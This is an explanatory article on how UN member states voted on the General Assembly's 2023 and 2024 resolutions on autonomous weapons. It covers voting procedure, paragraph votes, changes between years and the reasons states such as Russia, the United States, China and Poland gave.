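# Votes, opponents and abstainers on the UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons

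## How the UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human input. Since 2023, the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has voted every year on a resolution about these weapons. Austria leads the drafting. Most states have voted for the resolution each time, while a changing group that includes several of the largest military powers has voted against it or abstained. Interpreting these votes takes some knowledge of the Assembly's procedure, because a state can oppose one paragraph of a resolution and still vote for the whole, and a state with no recorded vote may have been absent for reasons unrelated to weapons.

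An armed drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot watches its video feed and decides to fire at a truck, however far away the pilot sits. It is one if an operator sends it to circle over a valley for an hour, and its software compares the camera image with stored patterns of military vehicles and attacks the first match. The operator chose the valley and the kind of target, but nobody chose the specific vehicle or the moment of attack. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) notes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but within narrow limits on where and for how long they operate. UN texts usually add the word "lethal" and campaigners prefer "killer robots", but the terms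 refer to the same weapons.

### Why the subject came to New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work and must also reach consensus. Automated Decision Research, which tracks states' positions, counted 70 parties that had said by September 2026 they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). That is more than half of the parties and could have been enough to open negotiations in a body that votes, but a CCW conference that November ended with two more years of talks and no commitment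 to binding rules.

The same rule lets each party block procedural decisions. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting only if the meeting restricted observers' participation. The parties held the three-day meeting informally instead.

The case for consensus is that rules on a weapon achieve little if the states that build it stay outside them, and a text that every party can accept might draw those states in. Critics answer that consensus lets the states with the most to lose from a treaty block one indefinitely. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that the CCW had run its course and called for a separate process, with a deadline, that would decide both procedure and substance by majority vote.

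The General Assembly decides by majority, and its members include more than 60 states that have not joined the CCW. It can also take up questions that had received little attention in Geneva, such as human rights law, proliferation and regional stability. Its resolutions place no legal obligation on member states, apart from decisions on what they pay into the regular and peacekeeping budgets, according to a handbook on the Assembly by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. The Assembly can make recommendations, commission a report from the Secretary-General or put a subject on next year's agenda, and a state cannot block any of these steps by voting no.

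Two appeals preceded the first resolution. On 21 October 2022 Austria read out the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The signatories wanted "internationally agreed rules and limits" and described an approach that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) and regulate the rest. They did not ask for a treaty. They praised the work done in the CCW, acknowledged that turning it into concrete outcomes had proven difficult, and urged all UN member states, not only the CCW's parties, to take up the issue more intensively. The United States, the United Kingdom and France signed. Russia, China, India and Israel did not. In *Ground-breaking UN joint statement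 on autonomous weapons*, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, said the politics around the text mattered more than the wording. It said Austria had given the statement broad appeal by stressing common ground and leaving contentious issues unresolved.

The second appeal went much further. On 5 October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked states to finish negotiating a legally binding instrument by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects no one can predict, such as those controlled by machine learning. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the place and duration of use, the types of target and the scale of force, together with human supervision and the ability to switch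 the weapon off in time. Less than a month later the First Committee voted on Austria's first resolution. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the call in August 2026 and warned that the risks had intensified.

### From draft to resolution

A resolution begins when a government formally submits, or "tables", a draft under an item on the Assembly's agenda. Drafts on weapons go to the First Committee, where all 193 member states have a seat. Each draft gets a number. Austria's first draft resolution on autonomous weapons was A/C.1/78/L.56, which stands for the General Assembly (A), its First Committee (C.1), the 78th annual session (78) and draft number 56 (L.56, where "L" means "limited distribution"). A resolution gets a different number once the Assembly adopts it, so the same text can appear under two numbers.

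Other governments can co-sponsor a resolution until it is adopted, and doing so is the earliest public sign of support. According to the Swiss account of the practice, the main sponsor and co-sponsors may not explain their votes. In the committees, negotiation normally starts after tabling, so a state that dislikes a sentence can try to get it removed before any vote. A resolution that returns every year tends to change only a little, but even a small change can lead a state to vote differently from the year before.

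The General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote unless a delegation asks for one. Any delegation may ask for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes how each state voted. Such a record therefore shows that at least one delegation did not want the resolution adopted without a vote.

Before the vote on the whole draft, a delegation may ask for a paragraph vote, which is a separate vote on one part of the text. If another delegation objects, the committee first votes on whether to allow it, after hearing at most two speakers on each side. A paragraph that fails is removed from the draft. If all the operative paragraphs fail (the ones that contain the requests and decisions, as opposed to the preamble), the whole draft fails. Separate votes are common in this field. On 1 November 2023 the committee held 21 votes to approve eight drafts on conventional weapons, so at most eight of those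 votes can have been on a whole text, according to the count in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

A state can vote against one paragraph of a draft and still vote for the full text. Suppose State X supports a draft that asks the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons, but paragraph 5 would also open a new round of talks in New York, and State X wants all talks to stay in Geneva. It asks for a separate vote on paragraph 5 and votes no, but the committee keeps the paragraph by 110 votes to 25. State X then votes yes on the full text because it values the report more than it dislikes the talks. Anyone who looks only at the final list will count State X as a supporter and miss its objection. If State X had cared more about the talks, it could have abstained or voted no on the full text.

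The committee then votes on the draft as a whole, and a tie counts as a rejection. Delegations may give a short statement of their reasons, called an explanation of vote, before or after the voting, but they must wait until the committee has acted on the entire text to comment on a paragraph vote. These statements are the best evidence of why a state voted as it did, though they show only the reasons its government was willing to state publicly.

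Finally the draft goes to the plenary, the full General Assembly, which votes some weeks later and adopts the resolution. The committee and the plenary have the same members, so the second vote largely repeats the first. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the Assembly normally waits for the committee's report before it takes a final decision, and it debates that report only if at least a third of the members present and voting consider a debate necessary. States should explain their vote again only if they have changed it, so their reasons are mostly in the committee's records. The totals can still differ between the two votes because a delegation may miss one of them or receive new instructions in between, so vote totals should be compared only with others from the same stage.

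### Who counts towards the majority

The counting rule is short. Committees decide by "a majority of the members present and voting", and rule 126 in the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025) limits that phrase to members who vote yes or no. Abstainers "are considered as not voting". Rule 86 says the same for the plenary. A draft passes in committee when

yes votes > no votes,

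whatever the number of abstentions. In principle 12 states could carry a draft against 10 while 150 abstained. The only further condition is that a majority of the members, at least 97 of the 193, must be present when the committee decides.

The plenary has a second threshold for "important questions", which need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. These include recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security, so a resolution about weapons arguably qualifies. If it does, the 12 to 10 vote in the example would fail, because it would need 15 votes in favour. This threshold has not affected the outcome for resolutions on autonomous weapons, because yes votes have outnumbered no votes by far more than two to one.

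### No votes, abstentions and missing votes

A no vote shows that a government opposed the text as a whole and was willing to do so publicly, but not which part it objected to or whether it rejects all regulation of autonomous weapons. The government might want weaker rules, or the same rules from a different forum.

An abstention is harder to interpret than a vote for or against. A delegate has to be in the room and choose to abstain, but the abstention does not affect the result. A government may abstain because it shares the aim but dislikes one paragraph, because it does not want to offend an ally on either side, or because it opposes the text outright but sees no point in joining a handful of opponents. Only an explanation of vote can help distinguish these reasons, and many abstainers give none.

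Non-voting is the least informative category, because the record shows no yes, no or abstention. The UN's digital library counts such members separately. Its entry for the UN General Assembly resolution *Voting procedure in the Security Council* (1946) lists 36 yes votes, 6 no votes, 9 abstentions and 3 members as "Non-Voting", out of a membership of 54. Costa Rica is listed with no letter beside its name. The blank could mean that the delegate was in another meeting, or that the government preferred not to record a position. A member that falls two years behind with its contributions can also lose its vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter. Without other evidence, a blank should not count as opposition or support.

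The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library (2024) publishes an official dataset of the Assembly's recorded votes since its foundation. It has more than 900,000 entries, one for each state's vote on each resolution. The dataset leaves out paragraph votes and drafts that failed, so State X would appear only as a supporter.

To compare one year with another it helps to have a single figure that takes abstentions into account. The yes share is

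yes share = yes / (yes + no + abstentions).

In the 1946 vote, the yes share was 36 out of 51, or about 71 percent, counting the nine abstentions. The Assembly's own rule leaves out abstentions, which gives 36 out of 42, or about 86 percent. The yes share is used here only for comparison and does not affect whether a resolution passes.

The yes share counts an abstention as a no, which overstates some abstainers' opposition, and it ignores states that did not vote. Leaving out those states can mislead. In a hypothetical vote of 150 yes, 5 no and 15 abstentions, the yes share is 88 percent. If ten of the abstainers do not vote the next year and every other state votes as before, the share rises to 94 percent, although no government has become more supportive of the resolution.

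## The 2023 vote on the first resolution

In resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on how to address the problems these weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force. He was to deliver a report, with the states' submissions attached, at the Assembly's next annual session in 2024. The Assembly also asked him to invite comments from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and it put the subject on its 2024 agenda.

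The resolution did not open treaty negotiations or create a new forum. In *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the text as a step forward but acknowledged that it did not call for negotiations.

Austria submitted the draft, L.56, on 11 October 2023. The United Nations' library entry, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), lists 27 sponsors, including Austria, and by the day of the committee vote there were 43. The 43 included Germany, Mexico, Kiribati and Sierra Leone, but no nuclear-armed states.

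### Two votes, seven weeks apart

The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

The plenary adopted the resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted no again. The eight states that had abstained in the committee did so again, and Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan joined them. The permanent members of the Security Council split the same way both times: the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted yes, Russia voted no and China abstained.

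The resolution received 12 fewer yes votes in the plenary in December than in the committee in November, mostly because some states that had voted yes in the committee did not vote in the plenary. The United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the verbatim record of the committee session, and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) list how each state voted. Of the 164 states that voted yes in the committee, 149 did so again and two, Madagascar and South Sudan, abstained. The other 13 have no recorded vote in the plenary: the Bahamas, Belize, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. Three states that had not voted in the committee, Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, voted yes in the plenary, for a total of 152. Gambia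 had already told the UN Secretariat that it had meant to vote yes in November.

The 13 states probably had not turned against the text. The Bahamas, Belize and Sierra Leone had sponsored it. Two other sponsors, Antigua and Barbuda and Fiji, did not vote at either stage. Attendance was also low for all the First Committee resolutions the Assembly considered that day, three days before Christmas. The United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023) shows that all five adopted on 22 December drew 9 to 11 fewer voters than they had in the committee. The resolution on the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which the Assembly adopted on 4 December, drew nine more than it had in the committee.

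The other 13 of the 26 members that did not vote in the plenary had not voted in the committee either. They include Afghanistan, Azerbaijan, Venezuela and several small island states.

Only three states cast a different vote in December: Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstention, and Niger moved from no to abstention. None of them had spoken on the draft in the committee, so its record does not indicate why they changed. The share voting yes fell from 92.7 percent in the committee to 91.0 percent in the plenary. If the 13 absent supporters had voted yes again, it would have been 91.7 percent.

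### The eleven paragraph votes

Before each vote on the whole text, states voted separately on 11 of its paragraphs. The committee chair did not say which delegation had requested these separate votes. States kept every paragraph by a wide margin, as the table shows. Each tally gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order.

| Paragraph | Content | Committee | Plenary | Voted no in committee |
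|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | International law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons | 148-1-12 | 139-1-12 | India |
| Preambular 3 | New military technologies raise serious humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns | 151-0-11 | 139-0-12 | None |
| Preambular 4 | Concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation | 149-1-13 | 137-1-14 | India |
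| Preambular 6 | Notes a 2022 Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies | 148-5-8 | 137-5-9 | Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Preambular 7 | Acknowledges the contribution of international and regional conferences | 147-4-11 | 136-4-12 | Belarus, Mali, North Korea, Russia |
| Preambular 8 | Recognises the contributions of UN bodies, the ICRC, civil society, academia and industry | 152-0-12 | 140-0-13 | None |
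| Preambular 9 | Recognises the Secretary-General's efforts in his New Agenda for Peace | 152-0-13 | 138-0-14 | None |
| Operative 1 | Stresses the urgent need to act, in particular through the Group of Governmental Experts | 154-0-12 | 140-0-13 | None |
| Operative 2 | Requests a report on states' views | 150-0-16 | 139-0-14 | None |
| Operative 3 | Invites the views of organisations, civil society, scientists and industry | 152-3-9 | 139-3-10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |
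| Operative 4 | Puts the subject on the 2024 agenda | 154-3-9 | 140-3-10 | Belarus, Mali, Russia |

The individual paragraphs received fewer yes votes than the draft as a whole, partly because fewer states took part in those votes. In the committee, between 161 and 166 states voted on each paragraph, compared with 177 on the full text.

The paragraph that refers to a Human Rights Council resolution drew the most no votes, although the Council had adopted that resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations. Opponents objected to bringing human rights into a debate on weapons. Iran abstained on the paragraph, saying it supported human rights in principle but thought the subject did not belong in First Committee texts.

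No state voted against the resolution's main request, which was for a report, though Russia abstained on it. Russia voted against inviting civil society and industry to contribute, and against returning to the subject in 2024. It did not explain those two votes individually, but they are consistent with its conduct elsewhere. It also tried to restrict observers at a CCW meeting, and the 2024 agenda item meant that the subject would not go back to Geneva once the report was finished.

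The paragraph requesting a report drew the most abstentions because four African states (Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and South Africa) abstained on it while supporting the draft as a whole. Only South Africa explained why. It said that the CCW's parties had already made their views known, that the Geneva process deserved respect, and that the report would cost a substantial amount. It still voted for the full text because it believed the issue had needed proper attention for years.

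### Russia's objection and the reply to it

Russia spoke before the vote and made the most complete case against the draft. It mainly claimed that the text was meant to undermine the Group of Governmental Experts, which it called "the only and best forum" for the subject. Russia argued that the group includes all the key states doing research on autonomous weapons and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. The group had also adopted a substantive report that year. Russia concluded that moving the subject to the UN would be counterproductive and split the discussion.

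Russia also objected to the content. It considered the draft one-sided because it dealt only with risks. Russia argued that autonomous weapons could perform some tasks better than human operators, make fewer errors and help against terrorists and mines. It also argued that international humanitarian law already fully covers these weapons and needs no adaptation. It opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium on development or use, but was willing to discuss within the expert group how existing law applies.

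The sponsors could not answer in the same round of statements because sponsors may not explain their votes. The chair applied this rule during the session when he interrupted Germany as it began to comment on an ammunition resolution it had drafted with France. Austria did make a general statement on L.56, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023), a list compiled by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the committee. At a consultation in Geneva on 20 September, Austria's ambassador had said that the technology was advancing faster than the talks and that a resolution would give them new impetus (Stop Killer Robots 2023).

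Part of the reply was also in the draft itself, where operative paragraph 1 directs states to act "in particular through" the expert group. Türkiye, which abstained, said the sponsors had amended the text to emphasise the CCW's role. Poland, which considers the CCW the best forum, found that the draft linked the subject to the expert group "in a satisfactory manner".

Several states that voted yes without sponsoring the draft argued that a wider debate would help the talks in Geneva. Brazil had chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023 and had little reason to want it weakened. It said the group might benefit from a wider audience's views. Indonesia and Argentina welcomed the chance to hear from states that do not normally take part in the CCW. Pakistan wanted the talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the expert group and lead to a new protocol, and other UN bodies to play a complementary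 role on military AI.

Russia's objection is weak as a description of the 2023 text, because a report takes nothing away from the expert group and the Assembly created no body that could compete with it. The objection is stronger as a prediction of what the sponsors and their supporters wanted to do next. Egypt voted yes on every paragraph and said that rules should be developed under the UN, which it called the most inclusive platform. It also proposed putting the subject on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, another body outside the CCW. A permanent place on the Assembly's agenda would also give supporters of a treaty a forum where Russia could not block them.

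The two sides also disagreed about how well the CCW was working. In a paper published before the vote, Stop Killer Robots (2023) wrote that ten years of talks there had produced no concrete outcomes. Russia called the CCW's expert group successful. Japan pointed to an agreement in the group's 2023 report that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Rival states did agree on this, but it adds little to what the law already requires of any weapon.

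### Why the United States voted yes

The United States supported the draft, although it agreed with Russia that the CCW was the right forum. It called the CCW "uniquely appropriate" because diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and engineers from all interested states contribute there, along with civil society. It said it would not support a parallel process or anything else that undermined the expert group's central role.

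It voted yes because it thought the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the group's work, provided the report was balanced, included the views of all UN members and looked pragmatically for progress that could win consensus. Unlike Russia, it welcomed the invitation to civil society. It added that parts of the draft "could be further refined" but did not say which.

The United States' main reservation was that the time was not right to negotiate a legally binding instrument. It preferred a set of draft articles that it had submitted to the expert group in March 2023 with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These would clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and set out measures for complying with it. In its view, states could responsibly negotiate a treaty only after that work.

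The American and Russian positions were therefore closer than their votes suggest. Both governments wanted the talks to stay in Geneva and neither wanted treaty negotiations in 2023, though Russia rejected a treaty outright while the United States said only that it was too early. They voted differently largely because the United States expected the resolution to provide material for the Geneva talks, while Russia expected it to start a move away from them. A later resolution that asked for more than a report could lead the United States to reconsider, and it did eventually change its vote.

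Four states that co-wrote the draft articles gave similar explanations for their yes votes. Australia also said it was too early for a treaty and rejected parallel processes. Japan hoped the report would contribute to the CCW discussions, and Poland said other forums often lacked technical and diplomatic capacity. South Korea warned against "an arbitrary deadline", probably a reference to the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026. Canada and the United Kingdom voted yes without explaining their votes.

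These statements show that a vote for the resolution did not necessarily mean support for negotiating a treaty right away. After the plenary vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the 152 states that had approved the resolution to promote treaty negotiations. Some of them, including Egypt and Pakistan, wanted negotiations, but at least two had said on the record that they did not want them yet.

### India and the abstainers that spoke

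India was the only other state to explain a no vote. It too considered the CCW the right forum and said that parallel processes duplicate effort and resources. It was also concerned about scope, wanting the work to build towards agreed definitions, with an emphasis on the word "lethal", and objecting to concepts that states had not agreed on, such as regional stability. That concept appears in preambular paragraph 4, which only India voted against.

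India also cast the only vote against preambular paragraph 1, on the application of international law, without explaining why. It may have objected to the paragraph's mention of human rights law or to its use of "autonomous weapons systems" without the word "lethal", so the vote does not show that India thinks these weapons lie outside the law. India abstained on all four operative paragraphs but voted against the full text. In 2024 it abstained.

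China abstained on the full text and on every paragraph except preambular paragraph 3, which it supported. Its stated reasons were that a new Assembly discussion would harm the existing CCW process and that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems", which China regards as different concepts. The draft did use both terms. The choice of term matters because rules on all autonomous weapons would presumably also cover systems built to destroy equipment rather than to kill people.

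China also said that it supported negotiating a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", once states had agreed on questions such as definitions. This stated position was closer to supporting a treaty than that of the United States, which voted yes. How much China's commitment means depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. If the term covered only weapons that no human could ever stop, for example, a ban would affect few weapons that armies want.

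Israel shared both of China's objections. It asked states not to undermine the CCW with a parallel forum, and it warned that dropping the element of lethality would broaden the debate and slow it down. Unlike China, it considered existing humanitarian law sufficient for any future use of autonomous weapons. It wanted a cautious approach because the technology was still changing.

Türkiye said that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control were undesirable and conflicted with humanitarian law, a view close to that of many of the resolution's supporters. But it concluded that existing law was enough. Despite the amendments, it saw a risk of a competing process, and it complained that the draft used terms other than the one agreed by consensus in the CCW. It worried that restrictions could limit access to civilian technologies such as sensors and robotics, and that a treaty without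 an agreed definition might be open to abuse. It preferred to start with a code of conduct and confidence-building measures.

Iran explained before the vote that it found the definition and scope of the term "lethal autonomous weapons" unclear and objected to the reference to human rights. It also rejected preambular paragraph 7, on conferences, saying that one of the events, which it did not name, had deliberately excluded certain states and that regional meetings had no place in a global text. It said the expert group should concentrate on the CCW's own members and not try to broaden its reach.

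### States that gave no reason

Seven of the 13 states that opposed the draft or abstained in the committee did not explain their votes on it: Belarus, Mali, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia and Syria spoke that day to explain votes on ammunition, but neither mentioned autonomous weapons.

Belarus and Mali voted as Russia did in all 11 paragraph votes and on the full text, which suggests that they followed Russia's lead or coordinated with it. North Korea voted with them against the two paragraphs on human rights and conferences but abstained on the draft as a whole. The United Arab Emirates voted for all four operative paragraphs, so it supported everything the resolution asked for. It abstained on preambular paragraphs 3, 4 and 7, two of which describe the dangers of the technology.

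Niger abstained on every paragraph, voted no on the full text in the committee and then abstained in the plenary. The no vote could have been a mistake. Niger told the Secretariat afterwards that it had meant to abstain on two other drafts that day, but it did not correct its vote on this one.

Some observers and delegates attributed unstated motives to the opponents. A photo caption in Arab News Japan's *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) described Russia, India, Belarus and Mali as states "actively looking to use AI for military purposes". Egypt blamed the lack of progress in Geneva on some states' "misguided belief" that they could keep absolute dominance in the technology. Brazil said, more gently, that states with ambitions to develop these weapons would rather understand what the weapons can do before accepting restrictions. Neither country named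 the states it meant. An interest in military AI may well have influenced the no votes, but it cannot explain them alone, because the United States has the same interest and voted yes.

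## The 2024 vote and the rise in abstentions

In resolution 79/62 the General Assembly decided to hold two days of "open informal consultations" on autonomous weapons in New York in 2025. All member and observer states could take part, along with international organisations, the ICRC, scientists, industry and campaigners. This went further than the 2023 resolution, which had only asked the Secretary-General for a report. The consultations were to discuss that report, published in August 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries in the report, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups.

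The Assembly gave the consultations no power to negotiate a treaty and tied them closely to the Geneva talks. They had to support the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts and, if possible, take place after one of its meetings. The group's chair was to brief the participants. The Assembly also encouraged states outside the CCW to join it or attend as observers, and called on the group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025".

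Some of the resolution's supporters wanted it to go further. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official responsible for disarmament, regretted that the final text allowed only two days and did not focus more explicitly on regulation. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states", without naming them, for demanding changes that narrowed the resolution. Human Rights Watch named the United States as a leading opponent of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

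Despite these concessions, the draft, L.77, had fewer sponsors than the 2023 draft, which had 43. The UN General Assembly lists 28, including the State of Palestine, which is an observer. Germany and Fiji were among the 2023 sponsors that did not sponsor again.

### Which states changed their votes

The First Committee approved L.77 on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no both times. China, Estonia, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine abstained both times, and Fiji and Nicaragua joined them in the plenary.

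The roll-call published by the UN General Assembly shows these changes since the plenary vote of December 2023:

| State | December 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Ukraine | Yes | Abstention |
| India | No | Abstention |
| Fiji | No recorded vote | Abstention |
| North Korea | Abstention | No |
| Mali | No | Yes |
| Madagascar, Niger, United Arab Emirates | Abstention | Yes |
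| South Sudan | Abstention | No recorded vote |

Belarus and Russia voted no in both years, and China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Türkiye abstained in both. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted yes again.

Several of these changes have no public explanation. Mali had voted with Russia on every paragraph in 2023, and Niger had voted no in committee that year. Both voted yes in 2024, but this was not part of a general break with Russia. According to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, they joined Russia in opposing a resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention on the day of the plenary vote. The United Arab Emirates supported all 19 paragraphs that went to a separate vote, including two on the technology's dangers that were similar to paragraphs on which it had abstained in 2023. North Korea moved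 towards opposition, although it voted against only one paragraph, on international conferences.

Fiji was the only state to change its vote between the committee and the General Assembly in 2024, moving from yes to an abstention. It had joined the 2022 statement by 70 states and sponsored the 2023 resolution. In the 2024 committee it abstained on all 19 paragraphs, then voted yes on the draft as a whole. Its abstention in December fits those paragraph votes better than its yes vote did, but Fiji did not explain either vote.

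### More yes votes, but a smaller share

Human Rights Watch called the 166 yes votes a record and wrote of "wide and growing state support". The total had indeed risen by 14 since the 2023 plenary. But 17 more states voted, 184 instead of 167, so the yes share fell slightly:

2023: 152 / 167 = 91.0 percent

2024: 166 / 184 = 90.2 percent

The rise in yes votes came from better attendance. Among states that voted in both plenaries, seven left the yes side and four joined it, a net loss of three, but the yes side gained a net 17 votes from states that had a recorded vote in only one of the two years. All 13 states that had supported the 2023 draft in the committee and then missed the plenary voted yes in December 2024, further evidence that their absence in 2023 was not a protest.

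The committee votes are easier to compare because 177 states voted in both years. Yes votes fell from 164 to 161, or from 92.7 to 91.0 percent, so support among participating states declined slightly. It would not have declined if seven states had not moved from yes to abstention. If those states had voted yes again, the yes share in the plenary would have risen to 94.0 percent.

### The paragraph votes

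Russia and Israel requested votes on the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will. States voted separately on 19 paragraphs, up from 11 in 2023, and kept all 19. The table shows the 13 paragraphs that at least one state opposed, with yes votes, no votes and abstentions in that order. The names come from the UN committee's report.

| Paragraph | Content | Committee | Plenary | Voted no in committee |
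|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1 | Recalls the 2023 resolution | 146-1-9 | 148-1-9 | Russia |
| Preambular 2 | International law, including human rights and criminal law, applies to autonomous weapons | 142-1-11 | 145-1-10 | India |
| Preambular 4 | Concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation | 144-1-11 | 145-1-11 | India |
| Preambular 9 | Notes the 2022 Human Rights Council resolution | 146-2-7 | 148-2-7 | Belarus, Russia |
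| Preambular 10 | Acknowledges international and regional conferences | 147-5-5 | 149-5-4 | Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria |
| Preambular 13 | Notes the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty | 135-2-19 | 138-1-20 | Poland, Russia |
| Operative 1 | Notes the Secretary-General's report with appreciation | 143-1-12 | 146-1-12 | Israel |
| Operative 7 | Decides to hold the consultations | 133-3-19 | 136-2-20 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
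| Operative 8 | Invites the expert group's chair to brief them | 134-3-18 | 138-2-19 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
| Operative 9 | Sets the place, length and participants | 131-4-20 | 134-3-21 | Belarus, Israel, Poland, Russia |
| Operative 10 | Asks the Secretary-General to support them | 135-3-18 | 135-2-19 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
| Operative 11 | Asks to hold them after an expert group meeting, if possible | 134-3-18 | 137-2-19 | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
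| Operative 12 | Puts the subject on the 2025 agenda | 144-2-9 | 150-2-8 | Belarus, Russia |

In the committee, the five paragraphs on the consultations (operative 7 to 11) and the one on the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty each received between 131 and 135 yes votes, while every other paragraph received at least 142. Operative paragraphs 8 and 11 were meant to protect the expert group's role, but they drew almost as much opposition as the decision to hold the consultations, so opponents evidently objected to meeting in New York at all.

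Canada, Czechia, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea abstained on all five paragraphs about consultations, the resolution's main addition, but voted yes on the full text. They therefore appear as supporters in the final list. South Africa had done much the same in 2023.

### Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the Baltic states

Six of the seven states that moved from yes to abstention are in eastern Europe. None of the six is named among the states that explained their votes. Reaching Critical Will lists an explanation by the United States "on behalf of a group of states" but does not name the group's members, so some of the six may have belonged to it.

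Their votes on individual paragraphs indicate fairly clearly what they disliked. In the committee, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine abstained on the five consultation paragraphs and the one about a treaty, and Poland voted against all six paragraphs. Romania and Ukraine supported the other 13. The Baltic states and Poland also abstained on the paragraph welcoming the Secretary-General's report, and Lithuania and Poland each abstained on three further paragraphs. All six states supported the paragraph on the application of international law, including human rights law.

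The six were therefore content with most of the text and objected mainly to the consultations in New York and the reference to a treaty. All six had voted for the 2023 resolution, which contained neither. Poland's opposition to the consultations follows directly from the preference for the CCW it stated in 2023, though it put Poland on the same side as Russia and Belarus.

Poland may have softened its opposition slightly in December. Each of the six paragraphs it had opposed in the committee received one fewer no vote and one more abstention in the plenary. The simplest explanation is that Poland abstained on them.

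Nicaragua, the seventh state, had different objections. In the committee's paragraph votes, it supported both the consultations and the mention of a treaty. It abstained on three preambular paragraphs, which covered international law, the contributions of UN bodies and civil society, and the Secretary-General's New Agenda for Peace. It has no recorded vote on the full text in the committee, and it abstained in the plenary. The final list of abstentions can therefore include states that wanted talks in New York as well as states that did not.

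### Russia's wider opposition

Russia opposed ten paragraphs in 2024, up from four in 2023, and abstained on the other nine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) repeats the argument that the resolution was meant to undermine the expert group. Russia now said it was becoming clear that the sponsors' real aim was to hold parallel talks in New York, with new participants, "under the pretext of ensuring inclusivity". It even voted against the paragraph recalling the 2023 resolution, because it thought that resolution had the same purpose.

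Russia said the consultations added no value because the expert group already covered the legal, technical and military questions. It argued that separate talks could make it harder for the CCW's parties to reach consensus, and that states outside the CCW were already welcome in the expert group. This last point is hard to reconcile with Russia's own attempt to restrict observers in the CCW.

It also repeated most of its other objections from 2023, with some added detail. Like China a year earlier, it objected to the draft's mixed terminology, which it said could create legal uncertainty and hamper the expert group's search for a common definition. It argued that ethics and human rights law could not on their own justify banning a type of weapon, and it opposed "artificial deadlines".

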